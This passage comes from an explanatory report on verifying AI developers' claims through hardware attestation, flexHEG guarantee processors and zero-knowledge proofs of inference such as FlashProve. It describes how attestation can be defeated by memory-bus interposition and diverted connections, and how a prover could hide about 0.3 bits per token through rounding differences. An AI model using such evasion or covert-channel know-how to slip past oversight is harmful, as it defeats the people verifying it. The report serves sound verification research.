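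A company that owns its servers has both. If it could save $2 million by serving a cheaper model, the price of the equipment wouldn't deter it.

Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel repeated in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It had taken the same position on two earlier physical attacks, Battering RAM and Wiretap, which affected an older generation of its server processors. The new notice adds the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used in their speed tests, to the list of affected processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope.

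This position makes sense for a customer who worries about hackers or careless administrators but trusts the building's physical security. It doesn't help an auditor who suspects the building's owner. *Attestable Audits*, published four months before TEE.fail, assumed that encrypted memory would stop physical attackers. Its prototype ran on Amazon's system, which the accounts of the attack don't mention, but Schnabl and colleagues intended the design to work on Intel's and AMD's systems too.

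Attackers could exploit weaknesses published in 2026 without opening a server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the connections between users and protected environments. A user could verify a genuine server but end up sending data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's WhatsApp system, and a standards group is now using formal verification in its work on the protocol.

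Operators may also learn about a protected workload from its outward behaviour, such as its timing. *TDXRay* (2026) points out that most deployments do not try to defend against such leaks. In November 2026 the provider Phala disclosed that an attacker had been able to read users' requests even though the hardware was working as designed.

The objection from physical access is much weaker if the prover doesn't control the building. The company in the example rents its cluster, so it would need help from the cloud provider's staff to tamper with a server, and any of them might report it. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would further raise the risk of getting caught. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that verifiers should aim, much as nuclear inspectors do, for hardware that reveals tampering instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with.

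An auditor can also limit how much someone can fake with a stolen key. If the company has to log its replies, the auditor can rerun a sample on M, and a forged signature won't make another model's reply match M's. The auditor can then add up the work signed with each key to detect any key that has signed more replies than one server could produce.

### A separate guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which don't require anyone to trust the AI chip's maker or owner. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. It would also encrypt the traffic and sign statements about it.

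If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped all the secrets inside, including the signing key. The mechanism could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that each side could inspect it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this is feasible because the processor can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and publishing its design need not reveal trade secrets. Different parties could make the processor and the enclosure.

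The signed statements would work like receipts. Each one might record how many operations a chip had performed, which data it had used for training or which model it had served. Guarantee processors could combine their receipts, so that a developer could prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

A trustworthy count of operations from every chip would considerably strengthen the evidence that nothing else ran, because it would remove the uncertainty about software speed that makes accounting for chip time imprecise. It still wouldn't cover chips without a guarantee processor.

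The same processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. A state would be reluctant to accept this if a rival could withhold the update. They therefore leave open who would control the rules, which could be the chip's owner alone, a group of states, or something in between. An agreement could also use the receipts without the enforcement.

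So far flexHEGs exist mainly as designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called them "conceptual hardware modules", and the April 2026 taxonomy lists them among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They think high physical security could take several years to achieve. Nobody has published a figure for how much the processor would slow an AI chip by handling all its traffic.

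Adoption would take longer still. The taxonomy cites an estimate that on-chip operation counters, a related technology, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues note that some devices of this general kind could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

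Rival states also might not trust the result, because a general-purpose processor that encrypts all of an AI chip's traffic would be far more complicated than the simple chips that arms-control researchers have succeeded with.

### What attestation can support

Attestation on current hardware could already support several of the company's claims to a domestic regulator, if the regulator trusts the chip makers to be honest and the company has no unsupervised access to the servers.

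| Claim | What attestation could show | What the regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| M produced a given reply | A signed link between the reply and the hash of M | A review of the software that signs it |
| S was on | That the software released no reply before S had screened it | Tests of how well S works |
| M passed T | A signed score for the model in service | Confidence that T is a good test |
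| M served every user | That each user who checked was connected to approved software | Wide checking by users' apps, and connections that can't be diverted |
| Nothing else ran | Which chips were running approved software when challenged | An inventory of all chips, and evidence of what the rest were doing |

Attestation is most useful for the first three claims, because each signature applies to a particular reply or test. It would provide cheap, continuous evidence of whether a safeguard stayed on between visits, which annual audits miss. The regulator could check the company's signatures by replaying a small sample.

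Today's attestation can't support any of the five claims by itself when the two sides are rivals. Published attacks have needed only about $1,000 of equipment, and the prover would have a government's resources and control the building. At least one side would also have to trust chips from the other side's suppliers. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give verifiers the clearest view of how chips are used, but warn that states might have to replace insecure chips first.

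Rivals could still use attestation to decide where to inspect. A valid report would prove little, but a server that failed its check or stopped responding would give inspectors a reason to ask for a replay or a visit. Inspectors would have to base any finding of compliance on evidence that didn't depend on the prover's chips, such as traffic recorded by network taps.

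## Proof by cryptography

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip, as an attestation does. The company in the example would attach a proof file to a reply. An auditor with an ordinary computer could use the file to confirm that M's committed weights produced the reply, without seeing the weights. A false claim should fail the check even if the company had designed its own processors and written all its own software.

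Such a file is a zero-knowledge proof. Pal and colleagues write that these methods let a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here, the statement is that the weights behind a given commitment produce a given reply to a given prompt.

### How a proof of inference works

1. The company commits to M's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. It runs M on a user's prompt, sends the reply and keeps what it needs to repeat the calculation.
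3. It writes the calculation as a very large set of equations over whole numbers.
4. It produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy every equation.
5. Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can run a checking program, which accepts or rejects the claim.

The equations use whole numbers because whole-number arithmetic is exact and gives the same total in any order. To convert a model, engineers multiply its fractions by a fixed scale. With two decimal places, 0.37 becomes 37 and 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440, which stands for 0.4440, so the prover has to round it back to two places and gets 44. The rounding needs an equation of its own:

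4,440 = 100 × 44 + 40,

with the condition that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. All the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, which stops the numbers from growing. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input and result appear together in an agreed table.

Checking can take much less work than calculating. Most of a model's work is multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose a prover claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication would take 125 billion small multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

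*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*,

which takes 75 million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime *p*, a false *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, or less than one in two billion when *p* is just above two billion.

An auditor who doesn't have the weights can't calculate *B* × *r*. Proof systems therefore encode all the numbers so that an error anywhere changes most of the encoded values. The prover commits to the encoded values, and the verifier asks for a few at random positions and checks whether they are consistent. Random masks keep the revealed values from giving away anything about the weights. To avoid a live exchange for every proof, the prover derives the random positions by hashing its own commitments, which it can't do until it has fixed them.

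A proof system is sound if no prover can get a false statement accepted, except with a tiny probability. Designers commonly aim for 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, because a cheating prover could make many attempts in private. A proof is succinct if it is much smaller than the data behind the computation and quick to check. Cryptographers call a proof a zkSNARK if it is zero-knowledge and succinct and requires no live exchange between prover and verifier.

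### Falling costs

Producing the proof is the slow part. Peigné and colleagues report that an early system, ZKML, took about an hour to prove one run of a small GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM proved a forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, using GPUs and special methods for attention. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues still reported "tremendous overhead" in existing systems in *zkGPT*, and some of those systems couldn't handle language models at all. Pal and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best proofs for language models were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

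Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, which would be a serious problem between rival states. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model that needs no trusted setup and whose proofs stay the same size however large the computation.

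Proving speeds rose sharply in 2026. In August the start-up Attestable announced that it could prove 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable's system handled texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Time to produce proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million weights | About an hour for one run |
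| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one forward pass |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 17 billion of them active | 111 tokens a second |

### FlashProve

The last system in the table comes from Anthropic, which had publicly promised a prototype of provable inference, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented the result on 2 November, the work of a team that also included researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these measurements:

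| | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts, with 4-bit weights |
| Equipment for proving | One H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of memory |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed | 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests; 17 for one request alone |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 megabytes |
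| Checking each proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

Three design choices account for much of FlashProve's speed. The work grows with the 17 billion weights that each token passes through, not with all 400 billion. The prover works on finished requests, so it can process a whole text at once, as in prefill. It also loads the weights into the GPU one layer at a time, so one chip is enough. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), only one earlier system had proved inference with Maverick, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At its best speed, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token, though the two systems may have used different equipment.

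The speed of 111 tokens a second counts tokens in both prompts and replies. A batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each contains 24,576 tokens, which take the prover about 221 seconds. A request with a 924-token prompt and a 100-token reply therefore takes as long to prove as one with a 100-token prompt and a 924-token reply. The proof arrives minutes after the reply, so it suits audits better than live conversations.

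FlashProve's proofs are succinct mainly in size. Maverick's 4-bit weights are about 200 gigabytes, more than 10,000 times the size of a proof. But checking a proof is no faster than rerunning the model. At the speed implied by the 72-fold figure, about 8,000 tokens a second per GPU, an H100 server would rerun the whole request in about an eighth of a second per GPU used. The advantage for the verifier is that checking a proof requires neither the weights nor a GPU.

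The overhead ratio, 72 to 94, depends on a debatable baseline. Anthropic's team compared its prover, using 4-bit weights on one H100, with vLLM running the model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. The ratio leaves out the prover's processor cores and memory. It also rises when the ordinary server is busier, because large batches reduce the computing time ordinary inference needs per token. A company would face a higher ratio if its software were faster than vLLM or if it proved requests one at a time. At 17 tokens a second, the overhead is about 460.

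The 1,024-token limit is a more immediate obstacle. The average request on OpenRouter is about 6,000 tokens, almost six times the limit. It would fit in Attestable's window. If all of Gemma's weights are active for each token, the two systems prove roughly the same amount of calculation per second. Anthropic has published its code, but Attestable had not published its own when it announced its figures.

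### Proving a random sample

Proving every reply would still take an excessive amount of hardware and storage. If a service received ten million full-length FlashProve requests a day, about 15 H100s could answer them at the baseline speed, but proving them all would take more than 1,000 H100s. The proofs would fill 188 terabytes a day.

An auditor needs only a random sample. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" for examining evidence, if they mature enough to replace recomputation in sealed rooms. Either way, the verifier would choose from records that the prover had already committed to. If the company sets aside 0.1% of its computing time for proofs, and proving takes 80 times as long as inference, it can prove

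0.001 / 80 = 1/80,000

of its tokens. That is a small share, but detection depends, as with replays, on the number of independent checks.

The usual objection is that nobody can prove a token by itself, because each token depends on all the text before it. An ordinary server stores its results for the earlier text and reuses them, so it only has to compute the new token. A verifier can't trust those stored results, so the proof has to cover the whole text. Proving the last token of a 6,000-token record would take about 80 × 6,000 = 480,000 times as much computation as generating it did.

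This objection rules out scattered checks of single tokens, but most of the argument still holds if one proof can cover a whole reply. The verifier would then pick 1 in 80,000 requests at random instead of 1 in 80,000 tokens. With ten million requests a day, the company would have to prove 125 of them. Those 125 records contain 750,000 tokens, but they count as only 125 checks if the company is sending whole requests to a cheaper model.

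| Overhead of proving | Requests proved a day | Chance of detecting one false reply in 1,000 within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80 times | 125 | 98% |
| 5,000 times | 2 | 6% |
| 1 million times | One every 100 days | 0.03% |

So the fall in overhead matters a great deal even with sampling. A budget of 0.1% of computing time would have been close to useless with the older systems. With an 80-fold overhead, it works against a practice that lasts a month, though it has only a 12% chance of exposing the practice on the first day. To prove 3,200 requests a day, the sample size used earlier, the company would need about 2.6% of its computing time. That is within the 10% that Cankaya considers acceptable but above the preferred 1%.

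These figures assume that the overhead would stay at 80 for longer texts, which FlashProve can't yet process. They also depend on how much of a reply each proof checks. Anthropic's system is meant to prove that a model produced a particular reply. A proof that checked only one output token would take nearly as much computation but provide much less evidence, because a cheaper model often picks the same token as M. If the two models agreed on 80% of tokens, each check would detect a substitute only one time in five, and the 98% in the table would fall to about 53%.

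Proving and checking short requests already takes only modest equipment. One H100 could prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. A single processor thread could check the proofs in about 19 hours, so a regulator could do the checking on a desktop computer.

Sampling inside each computation can save more time. The prover commits to all the intermediate numbers from a run, and the verifier opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but a false run is much more likely to pass any one check. Because the method relies on repeated checks and penalties, it works better against a covert adversary than against a prover that needs to cheat only once.

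### The model in the proof and the model on the chips

Existing systems prove that a whole-number version of a model was calculated correctly, while GPUs usually calculate with floating-point numbers and round as they go. Peigné and colleagues point out that the proof therefore covers a different calculation from the one the chips performed. They consider this acceptable for inference because the two versions nearly always behave alike.

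An adversary could still use the difference as a covert channel when two tokens are nearly tied. Informal experiments with several small models suggest that this channel could carry about 0.3 bits of hidden information per token, around three times the leak assumed earlier for inexact replay. Proving the exact floating-point arithmetic would remove this channel, but took about ten times as long in the same experiments. The company could instead serve the whole-number version to its customers, if it ran fast enough and its answers were as good.

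Most proof systems hide a model's weights but not its architecture. The verifier needs the equations to check a proof, and the equations show how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. Disclosing this doesn't matter for Maverick, whose design is already public, but disclosing M's design would give rivals information that the company may have spent years developing. The company could hide the design by proving that a general-purpose virtual machine ran correctly, with M's architecture supplied as private data. The equations would then describe only the virtual machine, but this kind of proof usually takes more work than one that uses equations written for a single model.

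### Faulty equations and formal verification

A proof can be mathematically valid and still mislead if the equations don't fully describe the model. In the rounding example, suppose an engineer forgot the condition that the remainder must lie between 0 and 99. Then

4,440 = 100 × 10 + 3,440

would also pass, and the checking program would accept 10 where the correct result is 44. Cryptographers call such equations under-constrained. Honest proofs pass as before, so ordinary tests don't reveal the fault. Engineers have repeatedly found faults of this kind in proof systems built for other purposes, and the equations for a large language model offer many places for one to hide.

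Constantin reports that Claude helped build FlashProve, and that Anthropic's team wanted machine-checked guarantees because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to Pogorelec, they proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, reveals nothing about the weights, and accepts honest proofs. The team also wrote a slow checking program in Lean that provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster C++ program for everyday use agreed with the Lean program on every test proof.

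An auditor who distrusts the C++ program can therefore run the Lean one. However, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, so people must still decide whether those match the software they care about. If someone wrote down Maverick's attention calculation incorrectly, Lean could correctly prove a theorem about the wrong model.

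FlashProve currently has this gap. The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the system separately, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, using an interactive viewer that the team supplies. This is much less work than reviewing every line of the proofs. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar division of labour for a tool that adds zero-knowledge to other proof systems. Claude took the main theorems from thirty pages of new arguments and translated them into Lean, so people could concentrate on the assumptions.

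The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has no formal guarantees. This doesn't weaken soundness, because a sound checking program rejects false claims whatever software the prover uses. The company bears the risk, because if a mistake in the program left out some of the random masks, proofs might pass every check while revealing something about M's weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

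A valid proof shows which model produced a reply, but not that the reply is harmless or the model is safe. It can also tie a test result to the model in service. If the company answered the questions in T with a proof for each answer, under the same commitment it uses for customers, the auditor would know that the same weights produced both the test answers and the customer replies. Proving 500 answers within FlashProve's limit would take about 77 minutes on one H100.

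The system around the model has to be verified separately. If the company adds hidden instructions to each prompt, the verifier has to know them or have a commitment to them, since the reply depends on them. If S is also a model, the company could commit to S's weights and prove its verdicts in the same way, but this wouldn't show that the company had acted on those verdicts.

A customer who checks a reply already has the text, but an auditor who samples other people's conversations does not and, to protect users' privacy, shouldn't need to read them. In principle, the equations could include the hashing of the text, so that the auditor compares only a hash with one from a network tap. The company would then not need a sealed replay site, and neither side would have to trust the other's machines. However, hashing inside a proof adds computation, and FlashProve's published speeds are for proofs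 about text that the verifier can see.

According to Razzaq, one of the uses Anthropic proposes is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. Proofs can partly support that claim by confirming that particular replies came from an approved model, but they provide no evidence about work for which the company submitted no proof. To find undeclared work, the regulator would still have to account for the chips' time, including time spent producing proofs.

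### A blueprint for training runs

Proving training is much harder, because a run has millions of steps and each one changes the weights. Baker and colleagues estimated that a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Peigné and colleagues argue that this figure applies only to systems that try to prove the whole calculation. In their 2026 blueprint, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure before the run. During the run, the developer commits to selected intermediate results, while network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer reruns each one and proves that the results fit the commitments and the recorded traffic.

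By one estimate, this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight Llama model. Most of that would come from making the chips' results exactly repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. The developer would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the latest 100 training steps.

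Nobody has built the full system or measured its performance at this scale. Peigné and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The design checks the chips' real floating-point arithmetic and keeps the architecture secret, which would remove two drawbacks of current proofs of inference. But it doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, so it would miss much of the training behind today's leading models.
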